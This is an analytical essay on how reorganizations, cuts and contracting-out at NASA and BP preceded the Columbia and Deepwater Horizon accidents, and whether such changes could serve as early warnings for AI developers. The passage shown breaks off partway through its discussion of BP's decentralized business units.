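# Structural changes years before the Columbia, Deepwater Horizon and 737 MAX failures, and their use as early indicators for AI developers

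## The three accidents and what counts as a long-lead structural change

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019 are among the most closely investigated accidents of this century. Each has a physical cause and a longer explanation that starts years earlier inside the organization responsible. NASA had cut and contracted out Shuttle work. BP had split itself into business units, each with one manager answerable for its profit and costs. Boeing had merged with McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer, and moved its headquarters.

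If those changes helped cause the accidents, observers at the time might have recognized them as warnings. That matters to anyone judging a hazardous industry from outside, and lately to people trying to judge companies that develop advanced AI, which also merge, reorganize and replace their leaders.

### The accidents

Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven crew members died. During launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the leading edge of the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminum structure from the inside until the orbiter lost control. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its *Report Volume I* (2003), judged the management of the Shuttle program to be "as much a cause of the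 accident as the foam".

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil and gas rose up the well, the crew could not regain control, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, did not seal the well. The first gas alarms sounded at about 21:47 and the explosions followed two minutes later, according to the National Academies. Eleven workers died, the rig sank after roughly 36 hours, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to find the causes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board ran its own inquiry, and its report, *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), treats corporate governance and safety indicators as key issues.

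Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, thirteen minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesian and Ethiopian authorities investigated the crashes. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a staff report from the U.S. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examines how the aircraft was designed and approved to fly. Only the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, though they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records to work from.

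These verdicts support the longer explanation less than their tone suggests. Early on, the Columbia board decided that the accident was probably not a random event and widened its inquiry to budgets, history and culture. That may well have been the right decision, but it means the board found organizational causes after setting out to look for them. *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (McCoy, 2011) reports that an advance chapter of the commission's report found a failure of management at BP, at the rig's owner Transocean and at the contractor Halliburton. If two other companies failed alongside BP, BP's business units cannot fully explain the accident. The House staff blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration, the U.S. regulator. A merger two decades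 earlier is several causal steps removed from those failures.

### The terms

Much of the disagreement about these accidents comes from loose words, so the definitions need some care.

- A *structural change* is a merger, reorganization, relocation, large cut, contracting-out or change of top leadership that alters who decides, who checks and who pays. One example comes from a business-school case study, Ingersoll, Locke and Reavis's *BP and the Deepwater Horizon Disaster of 2010* (2011): BP's exploration arm took responsibility for performance targets away from regional companies and gave it to the managers of individual sites.
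- *Lead time* is the interval between a structural change and the accident to which it supposedly contributed. Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997 and the first 737 MAX crashed in 2018, a lead time of 21 years.
- *Decision rights* are the formal authority to approve, delay or stop a launch, a well operation, an aircraft design or the release of an AI model. At BP in the late 1980s, a simple change to a proposal sometimes needed fifteen signatures, so fifteen people could hold it up.
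- An *independent safety check* is a person or unit able to stop or delay work whose budget and career do not depend on the people doing that work. The Columbia board wanted NASA to have one, a technical authority with sole control over waivers to the Shuttle's specifications.
- *Safety culture* means the shared habits and assumptions that decide how an organization treats danger when safety competes with cost or schedule. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a review panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, found signs that much of BP's U.S. refinery workforce did not regard process safety as a core value of the company.
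- A *latent condition* is a weakness that an earlier decision creates and that does no harm until other failures coincide with it. AHRQ's *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a glossary entry from the U.S. healthcare research agency, has the example of a hospital that uses several types of infusion pump, which makes it likelier that someone will program one wrongly.
- A *leading indicator* is something observable before an accident that should show the risk rising. A *lagging indicator* counts harm already done. BP's audit of the Deepwater Horizon in September 2009, which listed 390 repairs needing immediate attention, could have served as a leading indicator. An injury rate is a lagging one.

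The Baker panel found that BP had taken improving personal injury rates, a lagging indicator, as evidence of acceptable process safety, which is the control of fires, explosions and leaks. Falls and sprains are a different kind of hazard, so a refinery can reduce them every year while its pressure vessels get worse and its managers feel safer.

The definition of structural change is so wide that almost every large organization will meet it within any given decade. Judging whether such a change is a warning sign therefore requires base rates, meaning how common accidents are among comparable organizations, with or without the change.

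### The claimed causal path

People who blame a structural change for an accident are usually making four claims, in this order:

1. The change shifts money or authority.
2. A check weakens. A reviewer leaves, loses staff, or starts reporting to the manager whose work he reviews.
3. Later, perhaps many years later, someone makes a local decision that the old check would have caught, and nobody corrects it.
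4. A physical failure follows.

Documents usually settle the first claim, since reorganizations leave memos and budgets behind. Engineers settle the last. The claims in between are harder. The third requires showing that the old check would have worked, which means knowing what people who had left or lost their authority would have done about a problem they never saw. An account that goes from the merger to the crash without that step shows only that one came before the other. The longer the lead time, the more other events could have done the same damage.

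### Turner, Reason and Rasmussen

The idea that disasters develop over years comes from Barry Turner, a British sociologist. He examined the public inquiries into three disasters in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, and expanded the argument in his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*. *Barry Turner*, a scholarly retrospective on his work, describes the sequence. An organization starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate unnoticed. A precipitating event then exposes them, and the disaster, the rescue and a revision of the beliefs follow.

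Turner gave several reasons why nobody notices the danger during incubation. Staff attend to a decoy problem that hides a bigger one, and they dismiss complaints from outsiders. Information is scattered, the rules are out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. If insiders more or less by definition miss the danger in this period, any usable warning has to reach somebody who does not share their beliefs. Turner's inquiries included cases where outsiders had complained without effect.

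He also had a reason to look at the top of the organization. Random slips at the bottom mostly do not add up to a disaster, but a hierarchy turns decisions at the center into coordinated action by many people. When someone near the center makes a mistake, many people act on it together.

To explain what incubates before an accident, James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, distinguished active failures from latent failures in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). Active failures are the errors of pilots or control room staff that have immediate effects, while latent failures lie dormant until a local trigger combines with them. Reason compared latent failures to pathogens already in a body. The more latent failures a system has, the more likely an accident becomes, and people in higher positions can create more of them.

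Reason's numbers came from nuclear power. An industry body had analyzed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. On his reading, operators had initiated only about 8 percent of them, and most of the others began in maintenance or management decisions. This is decent evidence that trouble starts outside the control room, but much weaker evidence about structural change. The largest group of human performance problems was deficient procedures or documentation, and a plant can have bad procedures without having reorganized.

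A decade later, Reason (2000), in *Human error*, used the milder term "latent conditions" and said of the top-level decisions behind them that they "may be mistaken, but they need not be". A merger can be sensible given everything its directors knew and still leave a hole in the defenses, so showing that a structural change contributed to an accident does not show that anyone blundered in making it. However, Reason held that all strategic decisions can create latent conditions, so the category does not help an observer identify which decisions to worry about.

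Reason recognized this danger in the 1990 paper, where he asked whether systems have general indicators of health, comparable to blood pressure. He conceded that his metaphor would fail if people could identify latent failures only in retrospect, and argued that to be useful it needed a generic set of indicators with demonstrated links to accidents across many kinds of system. He was optimistic that such work could succeed given "adequate access and system knowledge", but outside observers normally have neither. When companies were matched on other variables, the factors he could cite as best distinguishing safe companies from unsafe ones were top management's concern with safety and, second, an effective safety information system. A structural change may or may not damage either of these.

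Reason also explained that managers lean toward production when it competes with safety in the short term because spending on production has fairly certain results and brings quick, clear feedback, while spending on safety mostly does neither. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) how pressures of this sort can move a whole organization over time. He pictured work as movement within three boundaries, which are bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers push for efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for ways to reduce their effort. People try small variations in how they do the job and keep the ones that save money or effort. Over time the organization moves toward the limit of safe performance, because neither group is pushing away from it. Safety campaigns counter this pressure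 only for as long as someone keeps them up.

The migration is hard to see because the defenses are good. A well-designed hazardous system has several layers of protection, so when one group takes a shortcut in its own layer, nothing happens, which looks like evidence that the shortcut was safe. The real safety margin depends on what other departments have done to their layers, and no single group has that information. Rasmussen concluded that defenses tend to decay systematically wherever cost pressure dominates, and that if one root cause were blocked, another would probably trigger the accident.

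This model makes it harder to blame accidents on structural change. An organization could drift to the boundary of safe operation without a merger, a relocation or any other reorganization, because ordinary people respond to ordinary incentives. A structural change can still contribute by increasing the pressure toward efficiency or by removing the people who resisted it. Rasmussen reported, for example, that a marine safety official expected safety at sea to decline because banks and investors were increasingly running ships in place of shipping professionals.

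### Cause and warning

Each accident therefore raises two separate questions: whether the structural change contributed to it, and whether the change could have served as a warning beforehand.

Investigators can show that a change contributed to an accident by working back from the accident through documents and testimony, and a single well-documented case can be enough. For the change to serve as a warning, observers must be able to see it at the time, without knowing the outcome, and it must occur more often before accidents than elsewhere. Checking this means looking at every organization that has made a similar change. Accident investigations do not help much with that comparison. Charles Perrow, the sociologist of "normal accidents", complained that they examine only the systems that failed and never the ones with the same characteristics that did not.

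A ferry disaster shows how the answers can differ. In 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. Rasmussen drew the causes as a tree. One branch is the operations managers' decision to transfer the ship to the Zeebrugge route, where the berth required a different docking procedure. Other branches include extra equipment from the shipyard, overloaded trucks and excess passengers. Reason described a ship trimmed nose-down because of an unusually high tide and the unsuitable docking facilities, with an overworked and undermanned crew under pressure to keep to the timetable.

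The transfer contributed to the accident, but it was a poor warning sign, because ferry companies routinely move ships between routes without an accident. The managers who approved this move could not see the trucks, the added equipment and the crew's working patterns together, because other departments and firms were responsible for them. Rasmussen observed that an analyst can easily identify the combination afterward. A merger is a larger change than a transfer between routes, but that does not make it a better warning sign. It affects more departments, so it can contribute to an accident in more ways, and it is harder to say in advance which departments to watch.

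A structural change can also predict accidents without causing them. BP lost $811 million in 1992 and cut costs dramatically to survive. Suppose that companies short of money tend both to cut staff and to put off maintenance. Staff cuts would then help predict accidents even if the cuts themselves caused none. An insurer could use them to set premiums, but a board could not assume that reversing them would make the company safer, because rehiring everyone would leave it just as short of money for maintenance.

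## NASA, 1991 to 2003: Shuttle cuts, contracting out and the return of program control to Houston

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, when hot gas blew through a joint in one of its booster rockets. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that managers had come to accept recurring trouble with that joint and that NASA's safety system had been "silent" about it. NASA responded by moving control of the Shuttle program from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington and opening a new safety office there. During the 1990s, before the loss of Columbia in 2003, it cut the Shuttle workforce by well over a third, gave most of the operating work to one contractor and returned control of the program to Houston.

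Nearly all the evidence comes from *Why The Accident Occurred*, the second part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report. The Board blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. It was much less sure that the changes of the 1990s had made the organization dangerous, although the order of events suggests that they had.

### A method, a motto and a set of cuts

Daniel Goldin, an aerospace executive, ran NASA from April 1992 to November 2001, longer than any administrator before him. Accounts of the decade that start with Goldin and his slogan, "faster, better, cheaper", tend to mix up three different things.

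The method was meant for robotic missions. NASA planned more of them at lower cost, and launches rose after 1992, although two Mars missions failed in 1999. That trade is defensible for Mars probes, because nobody is aboard and an agency that flies many cheap ones can accept losing a few, but the same reasoning does not apply to an orbiter carrying seven people.

In 1990 a White House committee led by Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, warned that NASA was attempting too much for its money and needed its budget to grow by about 10 percent a year. Instead the budget went from $14.31 billion in fiscal 1993 to $14.87 billion in 2002, a 13 percent loss after inflation. NASA's leaders responded by promising to do everything more efficiently instead of dropping a major program, and "faster, better, cheaper" became the slogan for the whole agency.

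In early 1991, about a year before Goldin arrived and less than three years after the Shuttle had resumed flying, NASA announced that it would cut the program's costs by 3 to 5 percent a year for five years. Its leaders were reacting to a perception that the agency had overdone its response to the Rogers Commission and that layers of inspection had produced a bloated safety program. Anyone who treated the change of administrator as the first warning sign would have started watching about a year too late.

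Goldin pushed the cuts much further. He admired the management thinker W. Edwards Deming and adopted his idea that headquarters should set strategy and leave operations to the operating units. Deming also held that checks and balances inside an organization are unnecessary and sometimes harmful, because the people doing the work should be responsible for its quality. Goldin also wanted NASA's engineers to move from the Shuttle to work on the space station and, eventually, Mars missions. In 1994 he called warnings that budget cuts would affect Shuttle safety "a bunch of crap".

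NASA had few other places to save money. Headquarters tried to close one of the three human space flight centers or to shift work between them, but the centers, their contractors and their members of Congress resisted. From 1994 the White House budget office insisted that any overruns on the space station come out of the human space flight budget, where the Shuttle was the only other large program. In fiscal 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the Shuttle to the station.

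### The numbers

These figures come from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's table of the Shuttle workforce. The last column divides contractors by civil servants.

| Year | Total | NASA civil servants | Of these, at headquarters | Contractors | Contractors per civil servant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 30,091 | 3,781 | 120 | 26,310 | 7.0 |
| 1995 | 25,346 | 2,959 | 62 | 22,387 | 7.6 |
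| 1997 | 19,476 | 2,195 | 20 | 17,281 | 7.9 |
| 2000 | 17,851 | 1,786 | 10 | 16,065 | 9.0 |
| 2002 | 17,462 | 1,718 | 12 | 15,744 | 9.2 |

The total Shuttle workforce fell by 42 percent, with NASA's own staff falling by 55 percent and contractors by 40 percent. By 2002 there were about a third more contractors for each civil servant than in 1993. This ratio is a crude measure of checking, since many civil servants did other work, but it is consistent with the internal complaints. About five-sixths of the reduction had happened by 1997, more than five years before Columbia's last flight.

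The number of people at headquarters fell from 120 to 12, partly because management of the program moved to Houston in 1996. However, the number had already halved by 1994, while headquarters was still in charge.

The board's prose sometimes disagrees with its table. In the prose, contractor staff fell from 28,394 to 22,387 between 1991 and 1994, and NASA's Shuttle staff fell from 4,031 to 2,959. The table lists those lower figures under 1995. For 1994, it lists 24,214 contractor staff and 3,324 NASA staff, so the program lost about 15 percent of its people in those three years, not the 22 percent the prose implies.

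The other mismatch is more serious because it makes a cut of almost a quarter of the Shuttle workforce look like an eighth. NASA reviewed its workforce internally over the winter of 1994 to 1995 and concluded that it could remove another 5,900 people without compromising safety. The board calls this "just under 13 percent" of the total, but the program had 25,346 people in 1995, and 5,900 is 23 percent of that. The workforce shrank by 5,870 over the next two years, so the headcount is evidently right and the percentage wrong.

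The White House requested $4.128 billion for the Shuttle in fiscal 1993 and $3.208 billion for 2003. The board puts the loss of purchasing power at about 40 percent over the decade. Its tables imply a smaller loss, roughly a third from 1993 to 2002, if Shuttle costs rose at the inflation rate it uses for NASA as a whole. Its chart of the Shuttle budget starts in 1991, which may explain the difference. Congress cut $417 million from the 1994 request, mostly by canceling a new rocket motor, so some of the fall did not reduce spending on operations. The Shuttle also flew less often later on, four times in some years compared with the usual seven or eight in the mid-1990s. That would justify some of the job losses, but probably not most of them, because the Shuttle needed a large standing workforce to fly at all.

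### The Kraft Report and the single contract

In early 1995 the Shuttle's projected needs for the next five years were $2.5 billion more than the White House was likely to approve. The program was managing 86 contracts with 56 firms. A committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of NASA's early space flights, looked for savings and in March published what became known as the Kraft Report.

Kraft's committee argued that the Shuttle had become "a mature and reliable system", about as safe as current technology could make it, and therefore needed less supervision from NASA. It also argued that the scattered contracts blurred responsibility and communication, so NASA should put a single company in charge of operations. The committee recommended that NASA freeze the design, make any modifications in occasional batches, and shrink its safety, reliability and quality assurance staff, all "without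 reducing safety".

The committee had a point about the contracts, but the rest of its argument depends on the claim that the Shuttle was a mature system, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their heat-shielding tiles, although the original specification allowed the external tank to shed no debris at all. This was known in 1995, and anyone judging the report could have asked how a mature system could violate its own design requirements on nearly every flight.

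In May 1995 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, objected that calling the Shuttle "mature" "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". It wrote that the Shuttle might never be ready for a complete design freeze. The panel was also angry that Kraft's committee had treated people with honest reservations as if they were conspiring to keep up an unneeded "safety shield".

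Historically, two engineering teams, one from the contractor and one from the government, prepared the shuttles for launch at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and checked each other's work. In August 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer there, wrote to President Clinton that removing the government team to save money was "the biggest threat to the safety of the crew since the Challenger disaster". He conceded that the double check was expensive, but thought it was the main reason for the Shuttle's success. He also thought that only people with a hidden agenda or a fear for their jobs would deny that losing the double check affected safety.

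NASA's leaders took Kraft's advice. Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, the two largest Shuttle contractors, formed a joint venture called United Space Alliance, and NASA chose it without a competing bidder. They signed the Space Flight Operations Contract on October 1, 1996. The contract initially ran for six years, and a later extension brought its estimated value to $12.8 billion. Two months after the signing, Boeing bought Rockwell's aerospace business, including its half of United Space Alliance.

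The older contracts had paid each firm its costs plus a negotiated profit, which gave the firms little reason to economize. Under the new one, United Space Alliance had to pass safety "gates" before it could earn any performance fee. The fee then depended on measures that included safety, readiness, on-time launch and successful landing. NASA kept 65 percent of any savings from cost cuts, and the company kept 35 percent.

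This design was more thoughtful than "NASA outsourced safety" suggests, but it had a weakness that Reason's account of managers' incentives would predict. A gate can withhold money only for failures that somebody detects and measures. The company received its share of a cost saving promptly and in dollars, even if the saving had removed a defense that nobody would need for ten years.

NASA kept ownership of the shuttles and the final decision to launch, but it replaced much of its "oversight", which meant inspecting the work directly, with "insight", which meant audits, reviews and performance measures. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the human space flight program cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones moved into the management posts that monitored the contractor. In this report's terms,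 an independent safety check became weaker because the people doing it saw less and knew less, although on paper they still had the authority to stop a launch.

Advocates had forecast that the contract would save $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s, but by one estimate it saved only a little over $1 billion in total in its first six years. A second phase, in which United Space Alliance would take over the remaining contracts, never happened. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama refused to hand over the ones it managed, including the contract for the external tank.

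### Back to Houston

In February 1996 NASA made Johnson the "lead center" for the Shuttle, a role it had held before Challenger. NASA did this because Goldin thought headquarters should confine itself to strategy. The change gave managers in Houston authority over Shuttle money and work at Marshall and Kennedy. Johnson and Marshall had been rivals since Apollo. The Rogers Commission had found that Marshall's managers kept problems to themselves and that project managers felt more loyal to their own center than to the program.

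Bryan O'Connor, who ran the Shuttle program from headquarters, told Goldin that returning program control to Houston would restore the flawed structure that had existed before Challenger. Goldin heard him out several times and went ahead. O'Connor resigned, and newspapers reported it, so an outsider could have picked up the warning within days.

O'Connor's resignation over the change in reporting lines was a stronger warning than an objection from someone who opposed every change, because he had already accepted large cuts. A year earlier he had briefed Goldin on the review that found NASA could safely cut another 5,900 jobs. His evidence was weaker. He said NASA had run the program from Washington for ten years without a mishap, but the fleet had been grounded for about two of those years. He was also inferring safety from an absence of accidents, a habit that investigators condemned after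 both Challenger and Columbia.

### Second thoughts, 1999 and 2000

Within a few years, NASA's leaders had doubts about the cuts too. Roy Bridges, the director of Kennedy, argued that they were too deep and threatened to resign unless headquarters reversed the downsizing of his civil service staff, especially those who worked on safety. Kennedy's Shuttle civil servants fell from 1,373 in 1993 to 615 in 2002. Bridges described the threat in testimony to the board after the accident, so outsiders may not have been able to learn of it at the time.

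In July 1999, one Shuttle flight had two close calls. Goldin had just told the White House that the country faced a "Space Launch Crisis" and that the budget for upgrades was too small to improve safety significantly. He then appointed a Shuttle Independent Assessment Team under Harry McDonald, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center. The team worked from October to December and reported in March 2000.

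The Shuttle Independent Assessment Team found that the processes that had made the Shuttle safer were eroding, mainly for lack of money and staff. In some important technical areas, only one person knew the subject. The team wanted NASA to hire its own people rather than more contractors, and to make its safety organization an independent overseer again instead of a "safety auditor". It warned against accepting a risk only because earlier flights had survived it. It also thought that problems on the shop floor were not reaching managers, and that the workforce was getting conflicting messages to cut costs and staff while supporting more flights for the space station.

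NASA acted on part of this and the cutting stopped, but the program never got back what it had lost. In early 2000 NASA announced an end to the downsizing and said that the human space flight centers would hire several hundred people immediately. Few of them can have gone to the Shuttle, whose civil service staff rose only from 1,777 in 1999 to 1,786 in 2000 and fell to 1,718 by 2002. NASA also cut its five-year plan for Shuttle upgrades from $1.836 billion to $1.220 billion within a year, because the cost of operating the Shuttle had risen and its budget had not.

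### From the cuts to the foam strike

After foam struck Columbia's wing, engineers had about two weeks to work out how bad the damage was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board draws several connections between the earlier changes and what happened in those two weeks and the months before them, some much stronger than others.

The most concrete link to the accident is Boeing's transfer of debris analysis from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston. Specialists in Huntington Beach had always run Crater, the model used to estimate how far debris would penetrate the orbiter's tiles. In October 2002 the Shuttle program predicted that the move would raise the risk to missions until the end of 2003, because few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. NASA and United Space Alliance wrote a transition plan but did not fully carry it out. Columbia's last flight was the first on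 which the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California. Nobody called the Huntington Beach specialists, although the foam was 400 times larger than anything Crater could model.

All four steps of the causal path appear in order in this episode, from the relocation to the loss of the orbiter. But the board says only that the older engineers "might have cautioned" against using Crater this way. Managers would then have had to believe them and attempt a repair or rescue, which the board thought might have worked. The lead time was also only months. The board treats the episode as typical of the turbulence from a decade of job cuts and management reforms. That is a reasonable opinion, but it does not show that the cuts of 1995 led Boeing to move an office in 2002.

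A second link involves NASA's safety staff, who were on the team assessing the debris and in the mission managers' meetings but hardly spoke. The board thought they lacked the resources and independence to do more. The safety offices got most of their money from the programs they were meant to check, and the Shuttle program decided how much safety work to buy. In Houston, a single division chief represented the center, the program and headquarters at different points in the process, so he had to assess his own activities. The operations contract had also moved safety work to United Space Alliance, which added another layer.

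Most of these problems predated the contract. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, found that the safety offices at NASA's centers depended on the activities they oversaw for funding. NASA had also set up its headquarters safety office after Challenger without giving it the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had asked for. The contract may have weakened the checks further, but the safety offices had never been independent.

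The contract is more plausibly responsible for a gap in hazard analysis. The tank shed the foam but the orbiter suffered the damage, so the hazard had to be analyzed across components. United Space Alliance delegated hazard analysis to Boeing, and from 2001 the Shuttle program no longer required Boeing to analyze how hazards in one part of the Shuttle affected the rest. The existing hazard report on debris was out of date and of little use, and the board thought that a stronger integration office would probably have insisted on updating it. One would expect such a gap when a program passes work down through two layers of contractors. But in 1992, four years before the contract, the integration office in Houston had already labeled foam damage an "accepted risk", while the tank managers at Marshall called it no safety issue at all.

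In late 2001 the White House, tired of overruns on the space station, replaced Goldin with Sean O'Keefe, the deputy director of its budget office, and effectively put NASA on probation. NASA had to show it could finish the core of the station on time, which meant launching a section called Node 2 by February 19, 2004. In October 2002 a piece of foam about a foot long came off the external tank of the shuttle Atlantis and hit one of its boosters. After earlier losses of this type that they knew about, managers had declared an "in-flight anomaly", which NASA had to resolve or explain before flying again. This time they only asked the tank project for an analysis, and they let its deadline slip until after Columbia's flight. Delaying flights to resolve the foam loss would have threatened the Node 2 date.

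If this pressure mattered as much as the board believed, the structural change closest to the accident came fourteen months earlier, when a new administrator was appointed with a mandate to control costs, and someone focused on the cuts of the mid-1990s would have missed it.

The best evidence that the Shuttle program had become worse at responding to possible damage is a comparison with 1988. On the second flight after the Challenger accident, debris from a booster battered Atlantis during launch. Mission control had the crew inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the robot arm, and the commander thought the underside looked as if someone had fired a shotgun at it. A tile was missing, and a thick metal plate beneath it may have saved the ship. In 2003, managers learned of the strike on Columbia on the second day of the flight but refused to request images. The comparison is imperfect,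 because Columbia had no robot arm on that flight and everyone in 1988 remembered Challenger, but it shows that the same program had once been able to investigate a debris strike during a flight.

### Evidence against blaming the cuts

Foam had been coming off the tank since the first Shuttle flight in 1981, after which NASA replaced more than 300 tiles. In 1983 a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches came off the same part of the tank as the foam that later led to the loss of Columbia. Managers closed the matter after workers repaired the orbiter, without correcting the cause of the foam loss. In 1990 NASA first called foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning something to fix between flights. The program still had more than 30,000 people then, and NASA had not yet announced its first savings target. The decisive mistake about foam therefore came before the workforce cuts and continued after them.

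The foam also came from the tank, which was never part of the contracting-out. Lockheed Martin made the tank under its old contract with Marshall, because Marshall had blocked the transfer to United Space Alliance. The upgrades that NASA postponed would not obviously have helped either. NASA's list of safety upgrades covers engines, tires, cockpit displays and the welding of the tank, but not the foam or the leading edge of the wing.

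Competent reviewers approved the cuts while they were under way. In 1994 the National Academy of Public Administration judged that the savings so far had come mainly from efficiencies that did not significantly affect what the program could do. A budget analysis the same year called them "a healthy tightening up". Both assessments came before the largest round of cuts, and NASA itself conducted the review that endorsed that round, at a time when it badly needed the money. But the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which had been scathing in May 1995, examined the new contract in November 1996 and found that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. An observer who relied on this panel, the most independent safety body available, would have been alarmed in 1995 and reassured eighteen months later. The board had the benefit of hindsight when it wrote in 2003 that these passing grades "proved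 temporary".

The change that O'Connor resigned over had been reversed by Columbia's last flight. In 2002 O'Keefe moved management of the Shuttle back to headquarters, and O'Connor returned to NASA as associate administrator for safety. At a review that October, the associate administrator for safety questioned the reasoning about foam, and as a result its loss was relabelled from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". At the same review, the headquarters safety office presented an estimate that there was a 99 percent chance of no foam coming off the same spot again. The office was an independent check and had the relevant facts, but it miscalculated. Using footage of earlier launches, the board put the rate of loss at about one flight in ten.

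The accident record also does not show that the cuts raised the risk. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body for Congress, estimated the Shuttle's reliability at between 97 and 99 percent per flight. Augustine's committee wrote a year later that NASA would probably lose another orbiter within several years. Both forecasts predate the cuts and rest on the vehicle's record. The Shuttle flew 88 times from its return to flight in 1988 through Columbia's last mission. At the estimated rates, NASA should have expected to lose between one and three orbiters, and it lost one. The cuts may still have raised the risk, since even a doubling would not show up in so few accidents, but they are not needed to explain why an accident happened.

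The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's own findings raise the most serious objection to treating the reorganizations of the 1990s as a cause. The Board describes organizational culture as "a powerful force that can persist through reorganizations" and changes of key personnel. In 2003 it found the same failings that the Rogers Commission had found in 1986 after the loss of Challenger, which preceded all of these cuts. If the culture was the cause, and it outlasts reorganizations, then those of the 1990s look more like background.

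The board never quite settles whether NASA's old habits had returned before the accident or had never gone away. In one place it writes that inadequate concern about anomalies, a silent safety program and schedule pressure "had returned" by the eve of the accident. Elsewhere it says that the dangerous aspects of the 1986 culture "remained unchanged". If the habits had gone away and returned, the obvious explanation is the loss of inspectors, experienced engineers and headquarters control. If they had never gone away, the cuts did little more than remove people who would have missed the danger anyway. The inspection of Atlantis in 1988 suggests that the habits had returned, while the treatment of foam from 1983 to 1990 suggests that they had never gone away. The foam evidence probably deserves more weight, because foam destroyed Columbia.

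The board's formal findings reflect this uncertainty. It wrote that there was "no straightforward answer" to whether tight budgets had threatened safe operation, though it thought that by 2003 the program was running too close to too many margins. It found no evidence that consolidating the contracts had by itself added technical risk, but it did find that the accompanying transfer of responsibilities had complicated the program and obstructed communication, and that making Johnson the lead center had revived some of the old rivalries. Its official statement of organizational causes lists years of constrained resources, schedule pressure, reliance on past success, barriers to communication and an informal chain of command, but not the contract or the move to Houston. The board's main remedy, an independent technical authority, was nevertheless a structural change.

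The warnings also differed in accuracy. Garcia feared that without a second team, workers at Kennedy would make a fatal error while preparing a shuttle, which did not happen. O'Connor expected the communication failures of the Challenger era to return, and to some extent they did. The safety panel's 1995 complaint about complacency was more accurate still, although the panel later softened its criticism. The most accurate warning came from McDonald's team, which in 2000 described an organization that took past success as proof of safety and did not hear its own engineers. The earlier critics had inferred likely harm from announced changes, while McDonald's team had spent three months examining the program from the inside, with access that no outside observer of the cuts had.

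## BP, 1990 to 2010: decentralized business units and cost targets

Some NASA engineers and safety advisers objected loudly when the agency made cuts to the Shuttle program. BP's reorganization in the same decade won admirers, and for years the company's profits seemed to support their view. BP then had an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005 and the Macondo blowout in 2010. Investigators of the refinery explosion criticized in detail how BP divided authority and money. The evidence that the same structure helped cause the Macondo blowout is weaker.

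### Browne's design

BP was in trouble before it decentralized. *British Petroleum (A), Performance and Growth* (Berzins, Podolny and Roberts, 1998) reports that BP made the first losses in its eighty-year history in 1992 and 1993, and that job cuts and reorganization had damaged morale. Robert Horton, who became chief executive in 1989, had set out to cut $750 million from BP's annual expenses. He removed several layers of management and 80 jobs at headquarters, and moved decisions from the corporate center to the operating divisions. David Simon replaced him in 1992 and continued the cuts.

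John Browne took decentralization furthest in BPX, the exploration and production division. Ingersoll and colleagues call his model an "asset federation". Each site was an asset with its own manager, who signed a performance contract with BP. The contract set targets, and the manager decided how to meet them. Managers then made similar agreements with the people working on their sites, so that everyone's pay depended partly on the site's results. When Browne became chief executive in 1995, he applied the model to the whole company, so a refinery could be a business unit much as an oil field was.

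BP later set out this arrangement in its "Management Framework", which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) summarizes. The corporate center supported the business units through specialist functions, networks and peer groups. The limits on the chief executive's authority over safety were very general. He had to consider how the safety consequences of his actions would affect long-term shareholder value, and no employee could substitute his own risk appetite for the shareholders'. An engineer who wanted a wider safety margin than his unit's plan allowed could easily appear to be breaking that second rule.

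Peer groups did some of the work that a central engineering department might have done at another company. Managers from different units met to compare results and learn from one another. Goold (2005), in *Making Peer Groups Effective*, observed that such groups usually bring modest benefits and tried to explain why BP claimed major ones. His reasons included a performance culture with clear deliverables and support from top management. He thought the groups suited companies that wanted their business units to stay autonomous. But such groups can only advise unit leaders and have no power to overrule them.

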